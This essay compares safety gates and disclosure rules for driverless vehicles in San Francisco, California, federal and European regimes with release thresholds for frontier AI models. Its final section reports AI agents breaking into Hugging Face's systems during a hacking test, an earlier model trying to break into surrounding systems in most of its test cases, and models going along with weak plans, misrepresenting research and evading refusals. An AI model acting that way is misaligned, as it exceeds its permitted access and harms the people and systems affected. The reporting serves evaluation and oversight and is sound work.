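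An auditor also needs to check exposure, the number of miles used to calculate an injury rate. A company with three injuries in 3.5 million driverless miles has a rate of 86 per 100 million, which fails San Francisco's threshold of 75. If it also counts a million miles driven with a safety driver, the rate falls to 67 and it passes. An auditor can compare the reported miles with odometer readings and staff schedules.

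To recompute a result, an auditor needs the underlying logs, which may be incomplete. One practitioner told Song and colleagues that complete logs were hard to get from vehicles, especially when staff had to transfer data by hand or reach cars in another region. If developers struggle to assemble their own records, an auditor will too, and should ask whether the missing ones have anything in common. Waymo's predicted collision rate also includes simulated collisions, which engineers produce by changing what happened in a recorded event and estimating the outcome. To check that rate, an auditor would need access to the simulator and evidence that it resembles real driving. Practitioners in the interview study named differences between simulation and reality as a persistent problem.

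The simulated part of the rate also affects which software version a figure describes. Waymo combines tests of the new release with driving data from earlier releases that its staff still consider relevant. This is reasonable, since every update would otherwise discard millions of miles of data, but someone has to decide how much of that data still applies. An auditor can examine that decision, but the audit report describes the version the auditor saw. The company may replace that version a few weeks later, while continuing to log the cars' driving.

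At Waymo, a team led by certified safety experts, separate from the people who run the evaluations, writes the safety case, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. These checks can catch mistakes that engineers make about their own work, but they are weaker protection against the company's wish to launch on time, because every reviewer works for the company. Favarò and colleagues report that single events have blocked entire deployments, but outsiders can't tell how often this happens or what happened in the other cases.

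### What logs do better

An auditor with perfect access would still know less about the system than the people who run it. Waymo's staff trace software bugs found in road driving and simulation to their causes and estimate the worst harm each could plausibly do. An auditor could check a sample of those judgements but probably could not repeat them all.

A developer can also find a danger sooner from its own log than an auditor can between phases. Waymo monitors its cars continuously and can suspend all or part of its service when it finds a new danger. An auditor who visits between phases might read about the same danger months later. If forced to choose, a city should prefer a company with a good log and no auditor to one with a good auditor and no log, because that auditor would have nothing to examine.

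Candour is the benefit of a developer's own log that is easiest to lose. In anonymous interviews, two practitioners told Song and colleagues that constraints on time, equipment and schedules can force teams to accept known limitations. An engineer who expects a regulator, a journalist or an injured person's lawyer to read a bug report may write a vaguer one, or raise the problem in conversation instead, which would weaken the audit's evidence.

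A regulator can reduce this effect by letting the auditor read individual bug reports without publishing them, while requiring it to publish totals and any unresolved disagreement with the company. The regulator can't remove the effect entirely, because a bad total still has consequences for the people who supplied it.

### AV STEP, an audit built into a federal scheme

US officials came close to testing an arrangement of this kind. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), known as AV STEP, proposed a voluntary national scheme for vehicles with automated driving systems. Step 1 was for cars with trained staff ready to take over, and Step 2 was for cars without them. Moving from Step 1 to Step 2 would have been a safety gate in the sense used here.

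A company that wants to take the safety drivers out of 200 cars in one city would first describe the operation by giving its boundaries on a map, the maximum number of vehicles, their highest speed, the speed limits on the roads, the conditions the system can handle and whether the public may ride. It could request a larger fleet than it had ready, but its evidence would have to support the full number requested.

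Next it would explain how the cars behave when things go wrong. NHTSA wanted to know under what conditions the system's design might allow a car to break a traffic law, what would make the car stop, and how many people would be available to help it, where they would be and how quickly they would respond. An auditor or regulator can later compare these commitments with what happened.

The company would also submit an independent assessment, which the proposal divides into four parts. Under the first, which sets the assessment's focus, an outside body with specialised experience would examine the safety case and the company's conformance to industry standards, and would review the organisation and its operations as well as the technology. It would also have to assess how well the system detects objects and avoids collisions.

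The second part is a summary report. The third is the context of the assessment, which readers need to know what the conclusions apply to. For instance, an assessment of 25 mph driving in dry weather would be poor evidence that a fleet is safe on wet freeways.

The fourth part is disclosures about reliability and credibility. These matter because the company would submit the assessment with its own application, so it would presumably find and pay the assessor. To address the incentives described earlier, the disclosures would have to cover the assessor's fees, its past work for the company, and any other assessor the company had hired and dropped.

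NHTSA would then review the application, ask for clarification and set terms and conditions. It would admit the company if the company had supplied evidence of well-documented engineering and enough technical and managerial resources to deal with safety concerns. NHTSA wrote that acceptance "would not be an assurance of safety", and that the data, methods and metrics needed for minimum performance standards did not yet exist. With no maximum injury rate to apply, the assessor would have judged how well the company supported its argument.

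Once in the scheme, a company would have to report periodically, after certain events, and when its operation changed. NHTSA would choose some of the topics and let each applicant propose the metric and threshold for them, taking account of the independent assessment. This made sense for a young technology and would have let NHTSA compare companies' measures. But it would also have left each company with considerable control over what counted as an event.

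The scheme differed most from a private audit in its rules on publication. NHTSA planned to publish much of what it received from applicants and participants and, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Sweeping Voluntary Program for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems*, would have done the public reporting itself. A company in the scheme could not have published only the favorable parts of an assessment it had commissioned. NHTSA could also have suspended or removed a participant that failed to report fully.

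### UL 4600 and a checklist for officials

An assessor could judge a safety case against a recognised standard, such as UL 4600 for autonomous products. NHTSA's notice *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) places UL 4600 among "process measures", which concern how a developer reduces risk while designing and refining a system. It treats measures of how safely the system performs as a separate category.

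An audit against UL 4600 and a check of San Francisco's thresholds would therefore catch different problems, and a regulator who wants to catch both kinds needs both checks. A company with an excellent safety case might still exceed the limit on the rate of two-minute stops. Another might pass every threshold by luck over a million miles, even though its safety case doesn't cover what the cars do when they lose power.

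The Center for Auto Safety, the consumer group that Jason Levine led when he proposed an expert panel, has since produced something simpler. Its *Computer-Driven Vehicle (CDV) Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) contains 34 yes-or-no questions for officials with no engineering degree, and covers driver-assistance systems as well as fully automated ones. One question is whether the company has a validated safety case, with UL 4600 as an example of a standard. The next is whether that safety case has passed an audit by "competent and qualified independent auditors".

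To help with the weaknesses of company logs, officials should ask whether the vehicles save enough data to find the cause of a crash, whether people with a direct interest in the crash can get that data, and whether inspectors can examine the car's sensors, data processing and test results on demand. AV STEP's assessment would have accompanied an application, whereas an inspector could visit on any day, including the day after a software update.

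The Center also alleges, without giving a source, that Tesla's cars change their recorded state from automatic to manual when a crash is imminent. A log entry marked "manual" would not be enough to test this claim, but an auditor could check it against sensor and control records from the seconds before each crash.

The checklist supplements a full evaluation and sets no numerical thresholds, so officials would have to decide for themselves what makes an auditor competent or documentation adequate. One of its notes identifies the main disagreement with developers. Companies commonly define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, the phrase in the title of Waymo's paper. The Center points out that a system that meets this definition still has risks that its developer considers reasonable, and that the public might disagree if it knew about them. It wants companies to disclose those risks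 before approval. Even a flawless audit of Waymo's twelve criteria would not settle whether those risks are acceptable, because the auditor would be checking whether Waymo had met its own targets.

### The comments on AV STEP and its withdrawal

Industry groups objected to what NHTSA was offering. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, warned that the reporting would probably cost most companies more than they would gain by taking part, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The ACES Mobility Coalition, another industry group, complained of unnecessary reporting and new operating restrictions with no meaningful safety benefit.

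The carmakers objected partly to the proposal's scope. In its comment, the Alliance (Auto Innovators, 2025) supported collecting data that would help NHTSA write future rules, but it wanted the agency to concentrate on open safety questions and leave the proposal's questions about equity, access and labour until later. NHTSA might have met this objection with a shorter form while keeping the independent assessment.

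The National Safety Council, a non-profit, by contrast wanted the scheme to be mandatory, arguing that companies should not be able to run unproven technology on unpredictable public roads. Commenters also disagreed about how a federal scheme should fit with state oversight.

Crowell & Moring report that commenters had concerns about the independent assessor, which NHTSA considered essential. The commenters had good reason for doubt, because the company would probably have been the assessor's customer. It would have been harder for NHTSA to appoint assessors itself in a voluntary scheme.

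NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026. In its official summary, it cited its re-evaluation, the comments and progress on other initiatives. According to Crowell & Moring, the full reasoning was that the agency had wanted to oversee a substantial volume of automated driving and now expected only "sparse participation". Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) adds that NHTSA thought its newer policies, including a wider exemption programme, would serve its aims better.

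The prediction about participation was probably right. A company whose cars meet the ordinary federal vehicle standards can put an automated driving system on the road without NHTSA's approval if it follows state and local law. By joining AV STEP, such a company would have taken on an outside assessment and regular public reports in return for some public trust. The scheme offered more to companies whose cars lacked required equipment such as mirrors, because it included a special route to an exemption. But in the spring and summer of 2025, while the proposal was still pending, NHTSA expanded one exemption programme and streamlined another, so companies could get the main practical benefit of AV STEP without the audit.

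Low expected participation is an argument against a voluntary scheme, but not against the mandatory one that the National Safety Council wanted. The withdrawal is therefore little evidence of whether independent assessment works, since NHTSA never ran such an assessment under AV STEP.

Some gates remain at the federal level. In July 2026 NHTSA exempted Zoox, which makes purpose-built robotaxis, from parts of eight vehicle standards. According to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026), one condition lets the agency issue operational authorisations and expand them as the technology matures. NHTSA can therefore control a company's progress in phases, but only if the company needs an exemption.

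NHTSA is also working on the missing performance standards. It has begun what it calls its first major update since 2017 to federal safety guidance for developers of automated vehicles. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, told Stillman in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that he wants objective tests of driving behaviour, so that a manufacturer can know with certainty whether its vehicle meets the requirements. An independent auditor could run the same tests and compare its results with the manufacturer's. Officials hope to finish the standards before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, but the consortium that NHTSA is funding to gather data for them is on a three-year programme announced in July 2026.

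## What rules for driverless vehicles make public

Until NHTSA finishes its performance standards, state permits are the closest thing the United States has to a legal safety gate for driverless cars. California has been the centre of testing and commercial service. Its rules specify in detail what a company must measure and file, but are much less clear about what the public can read.

### California before 2026

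California allowed companies to test automated cars with a safety driver from 2014 and without one from 2018. A company needed one permit to test with a driver, another to test without one, and a third, the deployment permit, to charge passengers or sell vehicles. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a paper for a legislative hearing, companies did not have to drive a set distance under one permit before moving to the next.

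A company testing autonomous vehicles had to send the DMV crash reports and an annual summary of its autonomous miles, its disengagements and the reasons for them. Both requirements ended once it had a deployment permit. Companies kept filing crash reports anyway, and federal rules also required them to, but the DMV learned about stalled robotaxis from social media and the news.

The duty to report therefore ended just as useful evidence began to accumulate. In the year to November 2025, all the companies testing in California drove a combined total of about 9 million miles. Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and September 2025. Over that distance, a fleet with the human average of 75 injuries per 100 million miles would have about 46 injuries, and one twice as safe would have about 23. A regulator could detect that difference over 61.5 million miles but not over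 50,000.

The DMV also had few ways to act on what it knew. The only penalties in the old rules were suspending or revoking a permit. In August 2023, when Cruise's cars were blocking emergency crews and freezing at intersections, the department had to persuade the company to halve its fleet.

In an earlier rulemaking, the AAA motoring clubs told the California DMV that it was unclear what data or criteria the department used to grant permits, according to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. The clubs also encouraged the department to consider how to explain its decisions to the public.

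### The rules of April 2026

The rules that California's DMV adopted on 28 April 2026 require at least 50,000 miles in each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A robotaxi company must therefore drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can sell rides. Companies with heavy trucks may drive up to 400,000 of the miles in each phase in other states, if they file the same reports on those miles as they would in California.

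These distances set only how much test driving a company must do. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which governs the final permit stage, contains no maximum rate for injuries, stalled cars or anything else. A company that had ten crashes in its 50,000 driverless miles would still have met the distance requirement. The DMV could refuse it a permit, but not based on a limit published in advance.

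The application does include data for calculating such a number. A robotaxi company must list its collisions, hard-braking events and immobilised vehicles for the year before it applies, and report its test miles. The department can calculate several of the rates in San Francisco's framework from these figures. The results would be imprecise over 50,000 miles. A company exactly at San Francisco's pilot-stage limit for vehicle retrievals would expect three or four retrievals over that distance, and could easily have one or seven.

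California no longer requires the annual disengagement report. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the report covered every deactivation of the automated mode, including precautionary ones, and gave no meaningful insight into safety. Stakeholders had argued for a narrower measure, partly because the old one was burdensome. There is a good case for the change, because the old measure made a company whose drivers took over at the first sign of trouble look worse than one whose drivers waited. A metric used to decide when automated systems advance should not reward waiting.

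The replacement gives companies more discretion. A test driver's takeover now counts only if it responds to a "performance relevant system failure", meaning a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. If a driver brakes because the car has misjudged a cyclist's speed, but every sensor and computer is working, engineers might disagree about whether the system was degraded or the driver was just being cautious. An auditor could check how a company applies the definition by sampling from all its takeovers, but the company no longer has to report all of them to the state. Applying San Francisco's limit on disengagements would require collecting the data separately.

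The other new measures are defined more tightly but also leave gaps. A braking event occurs when a car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. It counts only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, so no report is required when a robotaxi brakes hard for a shadow on a 25 mph street, where many of its trips take place.

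Under the rules, a stalled car counts as a "vehicle immobilisation" if it has stopped in an active lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, in person or remotely. The company must state how long the car was stopped, what staff tried before intervening, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle.

The power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 shows what this definition can miss. Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and the city's dispatchers called the company 31 times to get vehicles moved. One call was on hold for 53 minutes. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, the cars eventually completed their trips and returned to their depot. San Francisco's two-minute rule would count all of these stops, but under the new rules a stop of any length would not be an immobilisation if the car then drove off by itself, or after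 a remote worker gave it advice without taking the controls.

Companies report monthly while testing and quarterly once their vehicles are deployed. Each quarterly mileage report must give the distance each vehicle drove in automated mode, so the DMV will for the first time have the mileage needed to calculate safety rates for commercial service. The first report covers July to September 2026, the first full quarter after the rules took effect, and is too recent to show how companies are interpreting the definitions.

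The department can also now respond in smaller steps, by cutting a company's fleet, area or hours, or by ordering it to put people back in the cars. It can lift the restriction when the company supplies data showing that it has fixed the problem. This resembles San Francisco's demotion to an earlier stage, except that no published rate triggers it.

Once deployed, a company needs new approval for seven kinds of change, including driving in a new area, on a new type of road, at new hours, or more than 15 mph faster than its permit allows. For most light vehicles, the company must also test for another 25,000 miles. Adding cars and changing the software are not on the list, so a robotaxi company could grow from 50 cars to 1,000, or replace most of its driving software, without new approval, provided that its operating conditions and vehicle models stayed the same. San Francisco's framework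 limits fleet size at every stage but also doesn't require new approval for software changes.

### Who judges the safety case

The other new requirement is a safety case, in which the manufacturer must argue that its system is safe enough. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the manufacturer to show that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The manufacturer has to cover at least 14 topics, including how it tests the system, how its remote staff help the cars, and how it investigates incidents. It must give the average and maximum communication delay between a driverless car and the people assisting it. It has to describe only the "non-proprietary aspects" of the system's design.

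The manufacturer files a description of the safety case and keeps the case itself. The department reworded an early draft that could have been read as demanding all the evidence, because that evidence "may be highly technical and voluminous". The department also declined to name a standard, such as UL 4600, saying that no single standard covers automated driving. The manufacturer has to say which standards and methods it used, and the reviewer has to decide whether they were good enough.

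That reviewer is the DMV. Its review "may involve consultation with third-party experts", but the rules do not require it to consult any, and they do not require the company to hire an independent assessor, as AV STEP would have done. In comments on a draft of the rules, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, said that nobody had publicly defined the criteria for choosing these experts. The public also has an interest in those criteria, since an expert who consults for one robotaxi company might be reviewing its rival.

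Commenters also worried that outside experts would see confidential material. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the DMV answered that contracts would require the experts to keep it secret. This sensibly protects a company's designs, but if an expert disagreed with the department's decision, the public might never hear of it unless the contract allowed the expert to publish at least a conclusion.

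The low application fee is another reason to doubt that the review will be thorough. A company pays $3,275 to have a deployment application processed. That might cover a few days of a specialist's time, while a safety case for a robotaxi draws on years of engineering. Levine proposed an expert panel funded by licensing fees, but California's fees are too low to pay for one.

The final test in the review has also changed. The department used to have to be satisfied that the vehicles were "safe to operate on public roads", and must now be satisfied that they do not pose an unreasonable risk. The new wording is more realistic, because no car is perfectly safe. But Covington points out that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk". Two reviewers could therefore follow the rule and still reach opposite decisions on the same file.

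The DMV has strong powers to check what companies tell it. It can demand video and sensor data from the 30 seconds before a crash, which companies must keep for three years. After a credible report from the public, it can require a company to identify every incident of a given type and the software version involved. Company representatives sign their applications under penalty of perjury, and the DMV can suspend a permit if a company misleads it. A determined regulator could use these powers to carry out something close to an audit, but the DMV isn't required to do so before it approves a move to the next phase.

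### Keeping permit files secret

Under the deployment rules, the DMV cannot approve a fully driverless service until 30 days after it has publicly announced the application. Companies must also publish their plans for how police and firefighters should deal with the cars. The rules do not require anyone to publish the safety case description, the quarterly reports or the DMV's reasons for granting a permit. The DMV may choose to publish some of this, as it did with the annual disengagement reports. Anyone who wants the rest has to request it under California's public records law, and the company can object.

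Such objections can cover information that has very little to do with how a company's cars drive. When someone asked in January 2023 for all the test applications that the DMV had rejected, the robotaxi developer Pony.ai claimed that information about its insurance was a trade secret, according to the correspondence in MuckRock's *Rejected autonomous vehicle test permit applications* (2023).

Waymo applied to the California DMV for a deployment permit in early 2021 and marked the application as confidential. A member of the public asked for the file, and when the DMV proposed to release records from it, Waymo sued. According to Automotive Fleet's *Waymo Sues California DMV to Withhold Driverless Crash Data from Public* (2022), the company wanted to withhold data on driverless car crashes, which it considered a trade secret, and information about how it handles certain emergencies involving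 its cars.

The judge granted Waymo a preliminary injunction, which stopped the release while the case continued. Gizmodo reported that she found disclosure could give competitors confidential information about how Waymo's cars are designed and operate. California courts treat such injunctions as a drastic remedy, so she evidently took the trade-secret claim seriously. But she did not finally decide which parts of the file were trade secrets, and the ruling is weak support for keeping other kinds of records secret.

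A Waymo spokesman said afterwards that the company would keep sharing safety data, but that the detailed technical information it gives regulators is not always suitable for the public. The distinction has some merit, because a competitor could learn a good deal from a document explaining how a car handles a blocked tunnel but almost nothing from the number of times a car got stuck in one. Waymo had published data on 6.1 million miles of driving in Arizona.

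But a safety case mostly consists of the first kind of information. Under the 2026 rules, every applicant must describe how its system responds when it leaves the conditions it can handle, and how it manages emergencies. These subjects are close to the ones Waymo fought over, so companies are likely to make the same claims about their new safety case descriptions. Researchers and journalists may then have to fight for each description separately.

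### The utilities commission

A company that wants to carry passengers in California also needs permission from the CPUC, and the DMV's new rules don't change the commission's requirements. The CPUC collects data from robotaxi companies every quarter. Since 2025 it has required reports on incidents short of a crash, which a city needs to judge whether the cars are getting in the way. SFCTA found the first of these reports heavily redacted, and some older confidentiality claims were still undecided after more than three years.

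If nobody rules on a company's confidentiality claim, its figures stay private, just as if the claim had succeeded. The data matter most to the public in the first commercial years, when the fleet is growing and officials are still deciding where it may go. A ruling in 2029 on the stoppages of 2025 would come too late to inform most of those decisions.

In early 2023 the CPUC drafted *Resolution L-619* (2023) to deal in bulk with inadequate confidentiality claims over permit applications. It had received numerous records requests, two of which sought every application it held. There were ten applications for pilot permits with a driver, two for pilots without one, and two to convert a pilot permit into a commercial one.

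SVLG wanted the resolution to apply only to existing applications, with later ones considered separately. It also argued that regulators should treat more information as secret in a young industry than in a mature one. SFMTA, the agency that runs San Francisco's streets and public transport, replied that reviewing the same claims case by case would duplicate work and delay the release of records the public was entitled to see.

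SFMTA had the better argument on procedure. If a regulator decides in advance which fields can never be confidential, such as the date and duration of a stoppage, it can publish them the day they arrive. Companies could still ask it to withhold a description of their software. SVLG's argument about young industries is stronger for designs than for incidents, because the public most needs incident data when a technology is new.

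### Federal certificates and crash reports

Under the US system of self-certification, the manufacturer certifies that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards. No agency approves an ordinary car before it goes on sale, but NHTSA can test a certified vehicle, demand the evidence behind the certificate, or order a recall. Because no federal standard yet covers how an automated system drives, a company can truthfully certify a robotaxi without having measured how often it crashes.

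NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Under the June 2025 version, companies must report the most serious crashes within five days and the others monthly. The agency publishes the reports as a table that anyone can download. By mid-2026, companies were filing more than 900 reports a year.

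A company can keep three parts of each report out of that table by claiming they are confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative of what happened. Without the narrative, an outsider can see that a robotaxi hit a cyclist at a certain speed in a certain city, but not whether the cyclist or the car ran a red light. In 2025 Tesla withheld the narratives of its robotaxi crashes in Texas, while Waymo left its own readable. Waymo's example makes it hard for the industry to argue that publishing narratives is commercially impossible.

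California's new rules require companies to give the DMV the federal report for every crash in the state, "including full content", and to keep doing so if NHTSA withdraws its order. The DMV should therefore receive the narratives that NHTSA's table leaves blank. Whether the public can read them will still depend on trade-secret claims.

NHTSA's audit of Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, shows how little outsiders can see when the agency checks a company's assurances. NHTSA opened the audit in September 2026, and Tesla filed its answers as confidential. Federal procedure generally keeps such material private while the agency considers the confidentiality claim. If the audit ends without action, the public will know only that NHTSA had questions and was apparently satisfied.

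### Approval before use in Europe

In Europe, by contrast, a vehicle needs official approval before it can go into service. The EU has had rules for fully driverless vehicles since 2022, in Regulation 2022/1426, and the United Kingdom has passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Many countries also apply United Nations regulations. The first of these to cover a system of this kind was Regulation 157, on cars that keep their lane and speed without supervision. The table compares these rules with the American ones.

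| | Who checks before use? | Numerical safety threshold | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| California DMV | The department, with outside experts if it wishes | None; minimum test miles only | Notice of driverless applications; other files on request, subject to trade-secret claims |
| US federal rules | Nobody, unless the maker needs an exemption | None for automated driving | Crash reports, some with fields withheld |
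| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | A national approval authority or its technical service | An indicative fatality rate | Little beyond the fact of approval |
| UN Regulation 157 | A national approval authority or its technical service | Limits for particular manoeuvres, no injury rate | Little beyond the fact of approval |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | The government | None in the Act | Safety principles, a register of authorised vehicles, reports on performance |

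The EU's procedure comes closest to an independent audit between phases. The national authority, or a testing organisation it has designated, examines the manufacturer's safety concept, audits its safety management, tests the vehicle, and checks whether the simulations are credible. The examiners can look at confidential analyses on the manufacturer's premises, which avoids much of the dispute that Waymo took to court. The weakness is that the manufacturer usually chooses the testing organisation and pays its fees.

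The EU regulation also contains the closest thing to an official threshold for deaths. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, but a note gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative figure. At an average of 25 mph, this is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, less than a third of the 1.33 in San Francisco's table. By the calculation that gave 225 million miles for San Francisco's figure, a fleet would have to drive about 750 million miles without a death to show that it meets the European one. No manufacturer could do that before approval, so the examiners have to judge the argument and the simulations. The public can know the threshold but can't check whether a vehicle met it.

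After approval, EU manufacturers have to report serious safety events to the authority that approved the vehicle, but the regulation does not give the public the same access. Someone in Hamburg can be more confident than someone in San Francisco that an outside engineer has read the safety case, but may be less able to find out how often the vehicles crash.

The UN system works in much the same way, but secrecy matters more there because countries that apply a UN regulation under the 1958 agreement generally accept each other's approvals. One country's authority may be the only outside body that ever examines the evidence for a car sold in dozens of others. In January 2026 a UN working group backed a draft regulation that would cover automated driving much more widely. Its main elements are a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests, and reporting once vehicles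 are in use. The United States is outside the 1958 agreement, and the UN has worked on a parallel text that countries with self-certification could adopt.

The UK's Act does the most to inform the public. It requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles that aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard is more demanding than matching San Francisco's average driver, because that average includes drunk and distracted drivers, but the Act does not set a numerical threshold. The government must also monitor how authorised vehicles perform against the principles and publish its findings. It planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027, so the quality of those reports is still unknown.

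The Act also deals with events that a company leaves out of its log. It is a crime for a company to give the government false safety information or to withhold information it must provide, and senior managers can also be liable. This offence is more specific than California's general penalty of perjury, though prosecutors would still need someone to discover the omission.

The Act creates statutory inspectors to investigate incidents involving automated vehicles, much as air accident investigators do with crashes. They can obtain evidence from the company. Their job is to find the causes and reduce future risk without assigning blame, so an engineer who wouldn't be candid with a prosecutor might well tell an inspector why the car didn't stop.

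## What frontier AI developers publish and what outsiders may check

A vehicle needs approval from European authorities before it goes into service, but neither the EU nor the United States requires official approval of a frontier AI model. The developer uses its own safety framework to decide whether to release the model, and usually reports the outcome in a system card, a long public document about the model and the tests that informed the decision.

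### How a capability threshold works as a gate

An AI model reaches a capability threshold by becoming good at something dangerous, such as breaking into computers, whereas a robotaxi fleet exceeds its injury threshold by driving badly. An AI developer may still release a model that has reached the threshold, but only with stronger safeguards, so it has to decide whether the model has the capability and, if it does, whether the safeguards are adequate.

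Mistakes in testing tend to make a model look safer than it is, which favours release. A model may score low on a test of dangerous capabilities because it refused to answer, or because its testers gave it poor tools or stopped too early. To get around refusals, developers often test a "helpful-only" version of the model without the usual safety training. Refusals don't affect the crash data that car companies collect.

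The gate can also come long before public release. Unlike a driverless car parked in its maker's garage, a model that can attack computer systems might do so while its developer is still training or testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer.

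### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

Critical is the highest level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this level. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI believed that Astra had reached it. It released the model to the public two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

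OpenAI classifies a model as Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a broad goal. Neither condition contains a number. OpenAI does not specify how many systems count as "many", whereas San Francisco's framework specifies that a stop counts after two minutes.

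OpenAI began with automated tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. On this version, Astra ran its own code far more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

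Experts then directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built an attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user account to full control.

OpenAI concluded from the combined evidence that Astra met the threshold. This looks cautious, because the expert tests it describes cover only one browser and one operating system, while the first condition requires many systems. A company more eager to avoid the label could have argued from the same results that two systems were too few.

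OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for Sol. That leaves the company's classifiers and monitoring to catch the rest, about one request in twelve. In another test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried in 56% of cases to break into surrounding systems instead of solving its task, while Astra never did.

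These results show that Astra is better behaved than its predecessor, but they don't establish that it is safe enough, because OpenAI's post sets no minimum for either. The text of the post also doesn't give the number of tests behind the zero. At the 95% confidence level, Astra could misbehave up to 14% of the time if there were 20 tests, but only up to about 0.3% if there were 1,000. OpenAI's statement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm is a judgement.

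After releasing Astra, OpenAI updated some of its alignment evaluations, which test whether the model behaves as its developer intends, and added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. It had made both changes by 22 September, according to the change log in Astra's system card (OpenAI, 2026). A dated log like this lets readers separate the evidence OpenAI had when it released Astra from what it learned later.

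### Claude Opus 5.5 and the weapons thresholds

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise recruit to develop a new weapon.

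Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The reasons given are mostly comparative. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that had disqualified that model from CB-2. Readers have to consult Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, to learn what those weaknesses were.

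On two long virology tasks relevant to CB-1, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, where Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable. On virology questions that include images, it scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. On a test of whether a model can get around the screening that companies apply to orders for synthetic DNA, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether such models pass CB-1, so it treats them as if they do, as a precaution.

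The automated tests for CB-2 also produced high scores. In one, the model had to predict how well RNA sequences would work and design better ones, a task that 57 people had also done. Mythos 5.1 beat the benchmark, the 75th percentile of the human scores, on both parts. It also beat the benchmark for predicting which altered virus shells would assemble correctly. Anthropic still decided that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, because it regards these tests as necessary but not sufficient evidence.

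That decision rested mainly on the judgments of experts in biology and chemistry, who tried to plan catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rated that help from 0 to 4. A score of 2 means that the model saved an expert meaningful time. A 4, which no expert has yet given any model, means that its insights were comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0.

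Anthropic lists four weaknesses that it considers disqualifying: the model rarely produced new ideas, went along with weak plans until someone challenged it, sometimes misrepresented earlier research, and gave overconfident estimates. These may well matter more than a score on an RNA test. But Anthropic has no published rule for using them, or the experts' ratings, to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, so an outsider could accept every rating in the card and still disagree about whether this one had.

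Some of the evidence points the other way. In an exercise run with Frontier Design Group, an outside organisation, five teams of biologists and AI specialists used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists' work, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Frontier Design and Anthropic both concluded that generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise. A five-team exercise on a crop disease is weak evidence about weapons, but it did test whether the model can make up for missing specialists, which is close to what CB-2 describes.

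Anthropic also acknowledges that the experts mostly used an early helpful-only version, which probably had these weaknesses more severely than the released model. If so, the tests made Mythos 5.1 look further from CB-2 than it was. Anthropic found similar weaknesses in the released version and lowered its confidence modestly.

In a post on the online forum LessWrong reviewing the public evidence, MCNAIR noted that the decision depended heavily on evaluations that people have to run. These take time and money, and Anthropic says it may skip some of the most laborious ones for models that are not at the frontier. A developer that releases models weeks apart will be tempted to rely on comparisons with the last one it tested fully. Modest changes between models may add up to a large one, so there is good reason to compare each new model with the last fully tested one as well as with its immediate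 predecessor.

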